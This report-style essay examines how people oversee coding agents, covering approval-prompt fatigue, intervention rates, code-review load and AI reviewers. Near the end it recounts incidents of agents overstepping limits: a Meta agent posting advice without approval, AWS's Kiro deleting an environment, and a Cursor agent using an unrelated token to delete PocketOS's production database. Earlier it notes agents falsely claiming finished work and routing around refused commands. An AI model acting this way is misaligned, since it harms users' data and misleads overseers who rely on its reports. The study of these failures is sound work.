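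Wu and colleagues collected survey responses in August and September 2026 through social media, referrals and a paid research panel. They received 583 submissions and discarded nearly two-thirds as incomplete, duplicated, too fast or otherwise suspect. Of the remaining respondents, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. This seems to contradict the interviews, but the answers were self-reported, and a developer who glanced at the screen twice in an hour could honestly have given that answer.

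Respondents mostly intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than they asked for (51%). Only 34% intervened because the agent was about to run a risky command. So people steer largely to clarify an unclear request, and they have to do so while the misunderstanding is still easy to fix.

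Redirecting an agent partway through a task may not work well. Two of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed found it inefficient and unreliable, and one usually stopped the agent, rewrote the prompt and started again. Agents have improved since the summer of 2025, so this may be less true now. The problem matters for Claude Tag because people correct it mainly by replying in the thread.

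Only 20% of the respondents to Wu and colleagues' survey (41 of 203) logged or audited what their agents did. More (56%) inspected the code changes, but those don't show whether an agent read a file of passwords or deleted data along the way. The survey didn't ask about Claude Tag, but its results suggest that few people may read the record behind the link. The checklist is a poor substitute for that record, since 41% of respondents often saw agents claim to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken.

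### Why people stop reading approval prompts

An approval prompt stops the agent until a person answers, so it doesn't rely on someone choosing to look. But each prompt competes with the others for attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who click "approve" many times stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

The prompts also tend to be uninformative. Most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever is in the script. Of the 290 reports about agents and users' files examined in that paper, 80 involved users who had allowed actions without prompts, and 31 involved a prompt that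 didn't make clear what the command would do.

In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to make them go away. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that a long run of approvals may reflect habit or a need to keep moving, so it shouldn't be taken as a sign of growing trust. Refusing a command also has limits, because the agent typically looks for another way to do the same thing, even when the person objects to the thing itself.

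Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This figure alone doesn't show whether they pay attention, because someone who checked every command would also approve 97% if only 3% deserved refusal. To test attention directly, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command.

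The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands. They caught about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which software rather than a person checks each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. The software missed only six of the commands that the testers refused, so using both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

Anthropic ran this study while preparing to make auto mode the default, which it did for new sessions on most plans in August. The testers also worked in a test environment, where mistakes had no consequences for them. People protecting their own code would probably catch more than 13.6%. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, because it comes from comparing people working under the same conditions.

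Developers who review code carefully don't seem to be much more careful about approving an agent's actions. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that was not statistically significant. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of those who didn't. Heavier use of agents doesn't seem to explain this second difference, which remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used them.

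Claude Tag doesn't prompt users before routine actions, and this evidence suggests that they lose less protection than one might expect. They may lose more by not having to approve a plan. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. People who ask for a plan are presumably ready to read it, so the figure would be lower if everyone had to approve one. Still, a plan to remove the discount flag would give the billing engineer a chance to object before the agent changed any code.

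### How often people step in

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the main source on how people supervise agents in everyday use. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, collected full session records from open-source developers who agreed to share them. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses data from an analytics vendor's client companies. In the table, a turn is one stretch of the agent's work between messages from a person.

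| Source | What the data cover | What people did |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Anthropic, February | Interactive Claude Code sessions, late 2025 to early 2026 | New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and interrupted 5% of turns. Experienced users did so in over 40% of sessions and interrupted around 9% of turns |
| Anthropic, August | Interactive Claude Code sessions, June 2026 | Started 25% of sessions with permission checks switched off |
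| Baumann and colleagues | Almost 18,000 sessions with several agents, about 69% of them from Claude Code | Interrupted 4.5% of turns, and corrected, rejected or reported a failure in 45.7% |
| Jellyfish Research | Claude Code sessions at client companies | Were active for at most 30% of the time in 83% of the very longest turns |

These data come mostly from one product, which people use alone at their own computers, and none cover Slack. Evidence on other products is thinner, but *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) summarises a study of 11,579 sessions with Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Developers in that study rarely specified the whole task at the start, and managed the agent throughout.

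Baumann and colleagues' two percentages suggest that people mostly let the agent finish its turn and then object. That works for short turns, and the median in Anthropic's February data was about 45 seconds, but it works less well when the agent has been working for an hour.

Jellyfish Research's figure is less alarming than it looks, because it partly follows from the definition of a turn. A turn ends when a person types something, so the longest turns are bound to be those in which people typed little. Some of them also included nothing to supervise. For example, one agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated process to finish.

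Anthropic also examined agents that other companies had built on its models. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on complex ones. On complex tasks in Claude Code, the agent partly made up for this by stopping to ask questions more often than people interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues, by contrast, found that agents rarely stopped to ask. Questions would be especially useful in Slack because they arrive as new messages and can reach people who aren't watching.

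### Do experienced users supervise by stepping in rarely?

Anthropic interprets its February data optimistically. New users seldom need to interrupt because they approve each action, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. In this view, oversight depends on "being in a position to intervene when it matters", and requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

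The evidence on approval prompts supports the second half of this argument. People who stop answering prompts they weren't reading give up very little oversight. Some experienced users also clearly choose where to pay attention. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer named Kai, who runs three or four sessions at once and says he will "just check in when I need to". But when the agent reviews a colleague's pull request for him, he goes back to checking its work because other teams will see the result. People at Anthropic stepped in less often in late 2025 (3.3 times per session, down from 5.4), but the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks also doubled, so they may have had less to correct.

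The evidence that experienced users step in at the right moments is much weaker. The Decoder, a technology news site, read the same February data as showing that they "don't intervene much more often". Interruptions rose from 5% to about 9% of turns, or 1.8 times as many. If experienced users' turns also last 1.8 times as long, they interrupt no more often per minute of work than beginners do. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. Beginners who dislike what the agent is about to do can refuse at the prompt instead of interrupting.

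People often interrupt an agent for reasons other than correcting it. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the person supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the person had enough help to carry on alone.

Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave agents more freedom compensated for it in other ways. These developers approved actions without close review more often, and were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. The researchers suggest that these developers might have watched their agents more closely, but didn't test this.

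The view that people can supervise an agent while it works is more plausible at a terminal, where a programmer can watch the work scroll past and stop it with one key, than in a Slack thread. Even a skilled supervisor needs some sign that something is wrong, and a silent checklist gives few. The requester may also lack the experience to supervise, because a product manager can start the same task a senior engineer can.

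### How to tell skill from inattention

Interruption rates can't show how well people supervise an agent. Suppose two experienced users each interrupt 9 of their agent's 100 turns, 10 of which go wrong. The first user stops 8 of the bad turns and one good one. The second stops one bad turn and 8 that were merely slow. Both would have the same 9% interruption rate in Anthropic's data.

To measure supervision, researchers would need to know when the agent first went wrong, whether anyone intervened, and how long that took. They would also need to examine the turns that nobody interrupted, since those contain the mistakes that people missed. Baumann and colleagues' records are detailed enough for much of this work, but they don't show whether the developer was watching. Counting how much of the agent's code people keep isn't enough either. When agents wrote virtually all the code in a session,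 users kept 65% of the agents' code, compared with 56% when people and agents wrote the code together. Baumann and colleagues note that this difference could mean better code or less scrutiny.

Researchers could get a clearer answer by planting a visible mistake partway through a long agent task while participants did their own work. Half the participants would follow the agent in a terminal and half in a Slack thread. If experienced users caught more of the mistakes than beginners did, without stopping more of the sound work, that would be evidence of skill. Comparing the terminal and Slack groups would show how much the thread itself matters.

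Records of real work in Slack would also have to show who opened the thread and the session page, and when. Otherwise a task that nobody interrupted looks the same whether the requester checked it carefully or never opened the thread.

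## How much does code review catch after the work is done?

If nobody stops the agent while it works, people's next chance to catch a mistake is when they review the pull request. Suppose an engineer on the checkout team is reviewing the one that removes the discount flag. The tests pass, the description is clear, and eleven other pull requests are waiting.

### What reviewers of human-written code caught

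Most research on code review dates from before coding agents, when a reviewer could assume that a colleague had written the code and could explain it. Teams once held formal inspection meetings with set roles, but later moved to the lighter review common now, in which a few colleagues leave comments when they have time.

In 2013, Bacchelli and Bird found that people reviewed code mainly to find defects, with shared knowledge as an added benefit, according to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026). *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that the reviewers' main difficulty in the same study was understanding the change. In 2014, McIntosh and colleagues examined three open-source projects and found that code had fewer defects after release when more people had taken part in reviewing it. Teams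 that review thoroughly may also write code more carefully, so this doesn't prove that the reviews removed the defects.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) summarises research in which a smaller proportion of review comments were useful when changes were larger. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) notes that reviewers who didn't know why a change was made could become confused, which slowed the review.

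Yang and colleagues searched the history of 106 popular open-source projects and traced 689 bugs to the merged pull requests that introduced them. Each bug had got past whatever review the project did. None of these summaries gives the share of bugs that reviewers miss.

### What the reviewer doesn't see

A pull request shows the lines that changed, so reviewers can easily miss a line that should have changed but didn't. The checkout engineer sees the flag removed from the checkout files but doesn't see the billing job, because the agent never touched it.

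The engineer can ask the agent what else it looked at, as they could ask a colleague who had written the change, but the agent's answer may be based on the same search that missed billing.

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries about reviewing pull requests that AI had largely written, whether or not the work came from chat. Of the 195 who gave a substantive answer about how their communication had changed, 38% said they had to reconstruct the intent or context behind the code. One wrote that with a person's submission "it is easy to infer the thought process". The most common reason for postponing or skipping a review was a vague or generic AI-written description, which 65% of respondents chose, while 46% chose unfamiliar code that came without context or rationale.

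This might be less of a problem for a pull request from Slack, because it can link to the thread. But in the discount thread, the engineer would find a Friday deadline, a colleague's support and a doubtful emoji, but nothing about billing. Reading it would confirm that the team wanted the flag gone, which might make the engineer more confident in the change without giving them more reason to be.

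Nobody seems to have tested whether keeping a record of the prompts and decisions behind agent-written code helps reviewers find defects. Treude and Baltes reviewed 50 documents in which companies, maintainers and programmers discuss changing or replacing pull requests. Twenty-two included complaints that this information gets lost, but none included a test of whether keeping it helps reviewers. Treude and Baltes plan an experiment in which some developers see only the code changes, while others also see the original prompt, a short summary of the reasons, or the full session record. The results would show fairly directly how much reviewers lose by not having followed the chat thread.

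### What happened when one company doubled its output

The most detailed evidence on reviewers' workload concerns AI coding tools in general. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 at a mid-sized company that sells software to businesses. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked the developers to use AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer within a year.

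Developers started using AI at different times, so the researchers could compare each person's monthly output before and after they started. They subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same in those months, which removes the effect of anything that affected everyone at once, such as a holiday or a new deadline. The estimates cover the 564 developers who had been active for at least three months, including 113 who, according to the logs, never used the tools.

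The average active developer's pull requests rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He et al. attribute about a 1.5-fold rise to each developer's own use of AI. The rest of the increase occurred across the whole company at the same time, so they can't tell how much of it AI caused. The 1.5-fold figure is also an estimate, because they didn't randomly assign developers to use AI.

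The company's total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The table converts the researchers' percentages into approximate counts, starting from 100 pull requests before the rise.

| | Before | By spring 2026 |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 210 |
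| – with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| – approved without comment | 50 | 150 |
| Reviewed by no person | 11 | 100 |
| Reviewed by software | 19 | 260 |

People commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on roughly three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment doubled.

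Some of these silent approvals may have followed a careful reading, but reviewers with twice the load probably did not read everything as carefully as before.

Review became thinner across the company as the volume grew, but reviewers don't seem to have neglected AI-written changes in particular. By the end of the study period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. The researchers compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size. Those labelled as AI-authored were about as likely as the others to get a human review. They also received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review.

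Changes that got a proper review took longer to merge. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a written human comment took at least about 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall delays shrank again mainly because a smaller share of its changes went through this kind of review. Late in the period, the company also began to let software approve some changes.

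### What flat revert rates can show

As review decreased, reverts, which are pull requests that undo earlier ones, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. If human reviewers had been stopping many serious faults, one would expect that share to rise. He and colleagues also found that within 7 or 14 days of merging an AI-written change, authors were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than an unrelated feature.

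This is good evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse, which is all that He and colleagues claim, but it doesn't show why. Perhaps human reviewers would have found little in the changes they skipped, automated review caught the faults they would have caught, or the agents wrote better code than people did. The company may also have applied its AI label mostly to safer changes.

The number of faults can also grow while the revert rate stays flat. If 2 of the original 100 pull requests were bad enough to revert, the same rate would give about 6 in 310, and customers would experience six faults instead of two.

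Most bugs don't lead to a revert, because repairing a change is often easier than undoing it. At the company's April 2026 usage level, AI use was associated with 2.6 times as many bug-fix pull requests per developer, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests of all kinds. The researchers had no access to the company's bug reports, so they can't tell whether the extra fixes were for old bugs or new ones.

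The discount flag change would pass all of these checks. The finance team might notice the wrong invoices at the end of the month, after the 14 days had passed. The billing engineer would then fix the problem, perhaps in a different repository, so it wouldn't count as a fix by the original author. Nobody would revert the change, because the team still wants the flag gone.

Conditions at the company were also unusually favourable for AI, with no spending limits and many new repositories. Its developers mostly used Cursor and Claude Code directly, so the study can't show whether reviewers treat changes requested in a chat thread differently.

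### Do people review agents' changes less often?

Studies of public projects on GitHub disagree about this, and much of the disagreement comes from how they count.

*Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (Soualhi and Suleiman, 2026) reports one of the largest gaps between review rates for code written by people and code written by agents. The study examined merged pull requests from June and July 2025 in projects with more than 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark. Among 2,232 pull requests from outside contributors, who could not change the project's code directly, projects reviewed 82.7% of those written by people and 63.6% of those written by agents.

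The researchers express this as 63.7% lower odds of human review for agents' changes, after adjusting for size, tests and the project's popularity. Odds are the number of changes that got a review divided by the number that didn't. Projects reviewed about 4.8 changes written by people for each one they let through unreviewed, compared with about 1.7 for agents. The unadjusted gap in review rates is 19 percentage points, which is large but sounds less dramatic than 63.7%.

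Bodkin and colleagues studied open-source AI projects from October 2025 to June 2026. They found a typical monthly gap of 8.1 percentage points when they pooled all the pull requests, but no consistent gap when they calculated a rate for each project and gave more weight to projects with more core contributors.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A large project has ten core contributors and reviews 80% of its pull requests, whoever wrote them. A small project has two core contributors and reviews 40%, again regardless of author. The large project merges 100 pull requests from agents and 100 from people, while the small one merges 300 from agents and 50 from people. In the pooled data, 50% of the agents' pull requests get a review, compared with 67% of the people's, although each project reviews both at the same rate. Weighting each project's review rate by its number of core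 contributors gives 73% for both agents and people.

The pooled rate shows how much agent-written code gets merged unread, which matters to anyone who relies on that code, while the weighted rate is closer to the rate in a typical contributor's project. Soualhi and Suleiman's adjustments don't restrict the comparison to changes within the same project, so a similar mixture of projects could explain part of the gap they found.

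The samples also differ. Maintainers may treat an agent's change from a stranger differently from one that a colleague requested, and requests in a company's Slack channel are more like the second case. Timing probably matters too. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of merged agent pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 this had fallen to about 14%, roughly the same as for people's pull requests. But the paper also cites a study in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time.

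### What counts as a human review?

Agarwal and colleagues found that 40.1% of agent pull requests were examined only by the developer who had set the agent to work. Agents' changes get more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. Claude Tag's pull requests name an app as the author, so a requester who approved the work would look like an independent reviewer in the data.

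Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that 61% of 33,596 agent pull requests had no review from a person or from software. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, agents' changes were slightly more likely to get some review. But of the changes that were reviewed, only 8% of agents' were reviewed by people without any AI involvement, compared with 25% of people's.

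They also found that at least one person took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' changes and 31% of the people's. However, about a quarter of the human comments on agents' changes gave instructions to an AI tool, compared with under 2% on people's changes. A person who types "fix the failing test" is recorded as taking part in the review, but may not have judged the code.

Approval is a stricter measure. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined five projects, where almost all the agent pull requests came from Devin. It reports that someone other than the author approved 35% of the agents' pull requests and 53% of the people's. Nearly all the approved pull requests in both groups were merged.

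| Source | What counted | Agents' changes | People's changes |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Soualhi and Suleiman | A review of an outsider's merged change, mid-2025 | 63.6% | 82.7% |
| Bodkin and colleagues, pooled | A formal human review of a merged change, June 2026 | 71.2% | 78.8% |
| Bodkin and colleagues, weighted by contributors | The same | 78.1% | 78.2% |
| Duma and colleagues | At least one person among the reviewers | 30% | 31% |
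| *Merged, Not Measured* | Approval by someone other than the author | 35% | 53% |

Local habits matter to review, and in Airbyte, one of the five projects, agents' pull requests faced a stricter check than people's did. Colleagues approved only 17 of the 162 pull requests that people wrote, because authors usually merged their own work without approval. They approved 72 of the agents' 169, and very few of the unapproved ones were merged.

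Reviews can also become thinner while the review rate holds steady. Bodkin and colleagues counted human comments per thousand lines in pull requests that people reviewed. The count fell from about 4 in early 2024 to 1.4 by June 2026 where they detected AI use, and to 1.8 where they didn't. Longer changes may explain part of the fall, since the line counts include software-generated files that nobody would normally read. The count fell for both kinds of change, much as review thinned for everyone at the company He and colleagues studied.

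### Reviewers say they have become stricter

Rahman and colleagues' survey gives a different impression from the records. Only 19% of respondents said they set the same conditions for starting a review regardless of who had written the pull request. Two-thirds wanted an AI-written pull request to pass its tests before they reviewed it, and 42% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code.

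Passing tests weren't enough for many respondents either. The researchers asked about a refactor, a rewrite that is supposed to leave the software's behaviour unchanged. If the tests passed, 52% of respondents would probably accept a person's refactor without further explanation, but only 20% would accept an AI's. The true difference is probably smaller, since the question about AI always came second and was worded to ask about additional human explanation. Removing a retired flag is a similar change, because it is safe only if nothing still depends on the flag.

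Survey respondents may overstate their caution, and the sample could also explain much of the contrast. The researchers recruited many respondents from developers who had written review comments on GitHub. Developers who merge agents' work without looking at it leave no such comments, so the researchers were less likely to invite them.

Reviewing strictly also takes time. A reviewer who asks for a clearer description, for example, has to come back later and read the answer. Yet 78% of respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common.

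### When changes arrive faster than people can read them

GitHub reported that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month in June 2026, according to Treude and Baltes. They also quote figures from Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring developers' work. Faros compared its customers' periods of lowest and highest AI adoption, using data on 22,000 developers. The median time in review rose by 441.5%, and pull requests merged without any review rose by 31.3%.

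A vendor made these measurements, and Treude and Baltes did not reproduce them. They also compare different periods, so other changes at the same companies could have contributed. Depending on where the companies started, a 31.3% rise could take the share of unreviewed merges from 10% to 13%, or from 40% to 53%.

Faros's figure for unreviewed merges may also miss some reviews. Treude and Baltes point out that when people examine a change inside a conversation with an agent, the pull request doesn't record that review. The same would happen in Slack if the billing engineer read the agent's result in the thread, checked the code and replied "looks right". If a team reviewed all its work this way, its merges would appear unreviewed in GitHub's data.

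A reviewer with two hours can spend 20 minutes on each of six changes, but only 10 minutes on each of twelve. Some of that time goes to finding out what the change is for. If that takes five minutes per change, doubling the number of changes cuts the time left for checking each one by two-thirds, from 15 minutes to 5.

AI-written changes may also be longer. At the company He and colleagues studied, the median AI-written pull request had 66 changed lines, compared with 41 for the others. A fifteen-minute review of 41 lines allows about 22 seconds a line, while a five-minute review of 66 lines allows less than five.

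A reviewer can avoid this by reading six changes properly and approving the other six almost unread. The company's records fit this pattern better than an even spread of attention, since the typical reviewer commented on as many changes as before but approved twice as many without comment. This can be sensible if the reviewer picks the right six to read. The reviewer would probably approve the discount flag change almost unread, because deleting a few lines looks like tidying.

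The two hours could increase, since engineers who no longer write much code by hand should have more time to read it. More people at the company started reviewing, but far too few to match the extra work, perhaps because engineers used the time they saved to start more changes.

### Does automated review fill the gap?

Yang and colleagues tested AI reviewers on bugs that people had already confirmed and fixed. For each bug, they gave the reviewer the project as it stood at the time, along with the pull request's title, description and changes, but didn't tell it that there was a bug. The reviewer passed if one of its five most important comments identified the problem.

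On 1,000 tasks from open-source projects, the best AI reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs. Five months earlier, the best result was 47.7%. Newer models have come out since this test, so today's reviewers probably find more. In half of the tasks, people had caught the bugs before merging, and the AI found 79.6% of these. In the other half, people had noticed the bugs only after merging, and the AI found 64.2%.

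These two rates suggest that adding an AI reviewer is better than replacing human reviewers with one. If human reviewers caught 50 of every 100 bugs and the benchmark's rates applied, the AI alone would catch about 72, and people and the AI together would catch about 82. A team that added the AI and then dropped its human reviewers would therefore miss about 28 bugs instead of 18. The company that He and colleagues studied did some adding and some replacing, as automated review spread to most pull requests while the share with a human review fell from 89% to 68%.

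The benchmark probably makes AI reviewers look better than they would in many workplaces. Yang and colleagues tested them on another 800 tasks from one large company's private code, where they performed up to 25.5% worse. More of those bugs required knowledge of the project beyond the changed lines, which also makes the billing job hard to spot. The AI reviewers also did worse on large changes, where human reviewers need the most help.

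Some of the AI reviewers accepted misleading descriptions and code comments, and they rarely ran the code to check. If the agent that removed the discount flag described it as unused, an AI reviewer might accept that as fact, just as a hurried colleague might.

The benchmark doesn't measure how much time people would lose on mistaken comments. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which AI-written reviews helped expert developers find additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and didn't save them time. In a separate study of 4,335 pull requests at a company, developers acted on many of the automated comments but took longer to close the pull requests. Both studies presumably used weaker models than those available now.

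### Reviewing agents that need checking themselves

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a woman with no formal training in software engineering who used coding agents to build a platform for a healthcare practice. She could not realistically have reviewed the code herself, so she relied on a separate agent to review each change without seeing the conversation that had produced it. She then tried the result in a private copy of the system and decided whether to release it.

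Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her twice and examined six months of records. They found that the checks had become fairly broad. The checks already covered 69 of the 84 items in four sets of outside security and privacy standards, which nobody had consulted while building them. This shows that the checks addressed many known risks, though not that the platform was secure.

But the checks failed in ways that were hard to see. Several monitors confirmed that backup steps had run, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running and raised no alarm. A report calculated its pass rate only from checks that returned a result, which left missing checks out of the total. In the most serious case, a monitor wrongly classified a long job as a failure and repeatedly triggered repair attempts, which disrupted the practice's operations.

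The operator learned not to trust a test just because it passed. She had failures recreated to see whether the tests would catch them. She could judge a web page by trying it, but for something like a backup she had to rely on what the software reported.

The study covers one person's project and doesn't count how many bugs the reviewing agents found or missed. Most of the failures it describes involved monitors and audits, so it is weaker evidence about the review of individual pull requests. The reviewing agents came from the same family of models as the agent that wrote the code, so they may have overlooked the same kinds of mistakes. A team that uses one company's models to both write and review code takes the same risk.

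An AI reviewer might easily find the billing job, since it can search a whole repository for the flag in seconds. If the billing code is in another repository that the reviewer can't open, the search finds nothing. The checkout engineer, who has ten minutes for the change, could see "no issues found" in both cases. To tell the cases apart, the engineer would have to ask which repositories the reviewer had searched.

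## What do reported incidents show?

If every check misses the error in the billing job, the online shop will learn of it from customers who paid the wrong amount. The shop may then have to explain what happened, as several companies have after AI agents caused damage. Their explanations show how checks fail in ordinary work, but most come from people with a reputation to protect.

Reported incidents are easier to compare if we ask the same questions of each: how the request reached the agent, who had authority over the work, what the agent did, who could have checked it and when, what harm followed, and which facts are in dispute. Three incidents between December 2025 and April 2026 are documented well enough to answer most of these questions. As far as anyone has reported, none of the three began with a request in workplace chat.

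### Wrong advice on a forum at Meta

In March 2026, a Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent posted its answer in the forum without the engineer's approval, as The Information first reported in *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*. The answer was meant only for the engineer, according to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026).

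An employee followed the advice, which was wrong. For almost two hours, Meta staff could open company and user data that they had no permission to see. Meta rated the incident SEV1, the second-highest level on its scale.

Meta confirmed the incident but said "no user data was mishandled". Its spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, told The Verge that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question". Clayton added that the harm would not have happened if the engineer who acted on the answer had "known better, or did other checks". A footer marked the answer as automated, and Clayton said the employee dealing with the agent knew it was a bot.

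Meta is right that nothing went wrong until a person acted on the agent's advice, and a colleague could have posted the same bad advice. But because the agent posted without approval, the engineer who had asked for the analysis had no chance to check it before others could rely on it. The footer showed that software had written the answer, but presumably not whether the engineer had read it. The employee who followed the advice may have assumed the engineer had.

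It is hard to divide the blame further because The Verge doesn't report what the advice was, so an outsider can't tell whether an ordinary check would have exposed the mistake. It is also unclear whether the engineer had planned to post the answer anyway. ThreatCluster's *Meta's AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure*, a summary on a site that collects security news, mentions further issues in Meta's internal report but doesn't specify them. No other outlet seems to have confirmed this.

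### Two explanations for an outage at AWS

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, had a 13-hour outage in mid-December. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a system, and Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The newspaper cited four people familiar with the matter, according to GeekWire, a technology news site.

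Kiro normally needs two people to approve a change before it can push it, according to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* (2026). In this case, Kiro was using its operator's permissions, which were broader than intended because of a human error.

Amazon published a rebuttal the day after the report appeared. It attributed the outage to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. According to Amazon, the outage affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend, in one of its 39 regions, and no customer had contacted the company about it.

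The two explanations are compatible, since the misconfigured role explains why Kiro could delete the environment and the newspaper's sources describe why it did. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied the deletion. A person with the same excessive access could also have deleted the environment, but most engineers would hesitate before rebuilding a live system to make a change.

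Amazon also told reporters that Kiro "requests authorization before taking any action" by default, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Either someone approved the deletion, or Kiro didn't ask because someone had turned off the authorization request or its access made one unnecessary. Nobody has said publicly which happened. According to the Financial Times, a senior AWS employee said that engineers had let the agent resolve issues without human intervention, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

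Afterwards, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that this review had not been mandatory before. That seems to conflict with the two-person rule for Kiro, unless the rule covered the usual route for changes but not everything an engineer could do with direct access. Amazon evidently thought that letting one person access production without review gave too little protection, whatever it says about the role of AI.

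The newspaper also reported a second outage involving an AI tool. Amazon called the claim that it had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened in another part of Amazon.

### What Amazon said about its shop

In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four serious outages in a week, and one stopped customers from checking out for about six hours. Amazon's retail engineers then met to discuss the outages. A briefing note for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. The newspaper also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes.

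Amazon replied that only one of the incidents reviewed at the meeting had involved AI tools, and none had involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said the cause was "unrelated to AI", because its systems had let a user's error spread further than it should have. It also denied introducing new approval rules, and told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers did not need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes.

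Amazon's denial is narrow. It covers only about a week of outages, while the briefing note described a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025. A change can also be AI-assisted without containing AI-written code, as Amazon's example shows. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of the note, and that someone had removed the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. Amazon may have been hiding a problem, or someone may have corrected a mistaken first draft.

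In both the incident that Amazon does acknowledge and the one at Meta, a person followed wrong advice from software, so neither company's agent had to change anything itself. An approval rule for AI-written code would not have caught either incident.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage bookings. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database. The next day, while the data was still missing, founder Jer Crane published a long account titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

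The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and it was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing. It found a login detail that didn't match and tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the company's hosting provider, Railway. It needed an access token, a kind of password for software, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and hadn't realised that it could also delete data.

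The agent then sent Railway a single command, which deleted the volume in nine seconds. The volume held the live database, and the backups that Crane could see were deleted with it. He restored a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

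Railway recovered the missing data on Sunday. Crane said Railway's chief executive had it restored within 30 minutes of learning about the problem (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Someone who reads only Crane's original post would think three months of bookings were permanently lost.

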